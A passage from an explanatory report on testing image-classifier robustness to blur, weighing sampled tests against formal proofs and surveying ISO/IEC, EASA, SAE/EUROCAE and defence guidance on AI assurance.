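Such a gap matters little if the camera's angle changes from frame to frame, because the classifier will probably get the next frame right, but it matters far more if the condition stays the same. If 1% of sensors leave the factory with a blur that the classifier can't handle, the average failure rate is only 1%, but the classifier fails every time on images from those sensors. The infrared case is of this kind, and the verifier found failures for 212 backgrounds at fire intensities where random tests had looked satisfactory.

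A tester can partly answer this by sampling each section of the blur range separately. Twenty sections with 459 tests each make 9,180 tests, which take less than a minute for one reference image at the 5.9 milliseconds per picture that Pei and colleagues measured in 2017. A proof then adds only the assurance that no narrow gap remains within a section. That assurance is worthwhile when a unit could stay in such a gap for its whole service life, or when an opponent could look for one. For noise, weather and ordinary camera movement, sampling is the better basis for acceptance.

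### What standards and official guidance contain

According to the introduction to the ISO/IEC standard, statistical analysis can demonstrate that a system keeps its performance under varying conditions, but proving it requires some form of formal analysis. BSI's catalogue entry for the standard, *Artificial intelligence (AI). Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), lists the 2023 edition as current.

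ISO/IEC defines a network's domain as the set of possible inputs "characterized by attributes of the environment". In one example, a face detector's inputs contain faces of at least 40 by 40 pixels, more than 70% of each face is usually visible, and performance declines when the view is more than 30° above or 20° below straight on. A buyer could describe vehicles in the same way. The standard's definitions and clause headings do not name a set of image transformations, so a supplier who promises only to follow the standard has not committed to any particular rotation or blur.

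Civil aviation is developing more detailed rules. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first regulatory proposal on AI in November 2025. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or work with them. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this framework to each field of aviation.

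The work builds on EASA's concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. EASA acknowledges that researchers still have to find efficient and practicable ways to comply with its concept papers in several areas. Durand and colleagues cite this guidance and a roadmap from the US Federal Aviation Administration as their reason for choosing a runway classifier with low safety demands.

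The engineering bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard for aircraft systems that use machine learning. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gives a target publication date of June 2026. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) describes the draft as a process standard, which suggests that each applicant will still have to choose the transformations and ranges. EUROCAE planned to follow the standard with supporting information in June 2027, according to its *WG-114*.

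For military systems, the US Department of Defense has DoD Manual 5000.101 on the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, and the UK Ministry of Defence has JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI. Both apply to many kinds of AI, so the programme buying a particular camera has to set the blur range for it. Before paying for proofs, that programme should ask its test authority whether a certificate could replace any of the required trials or would only add to them.
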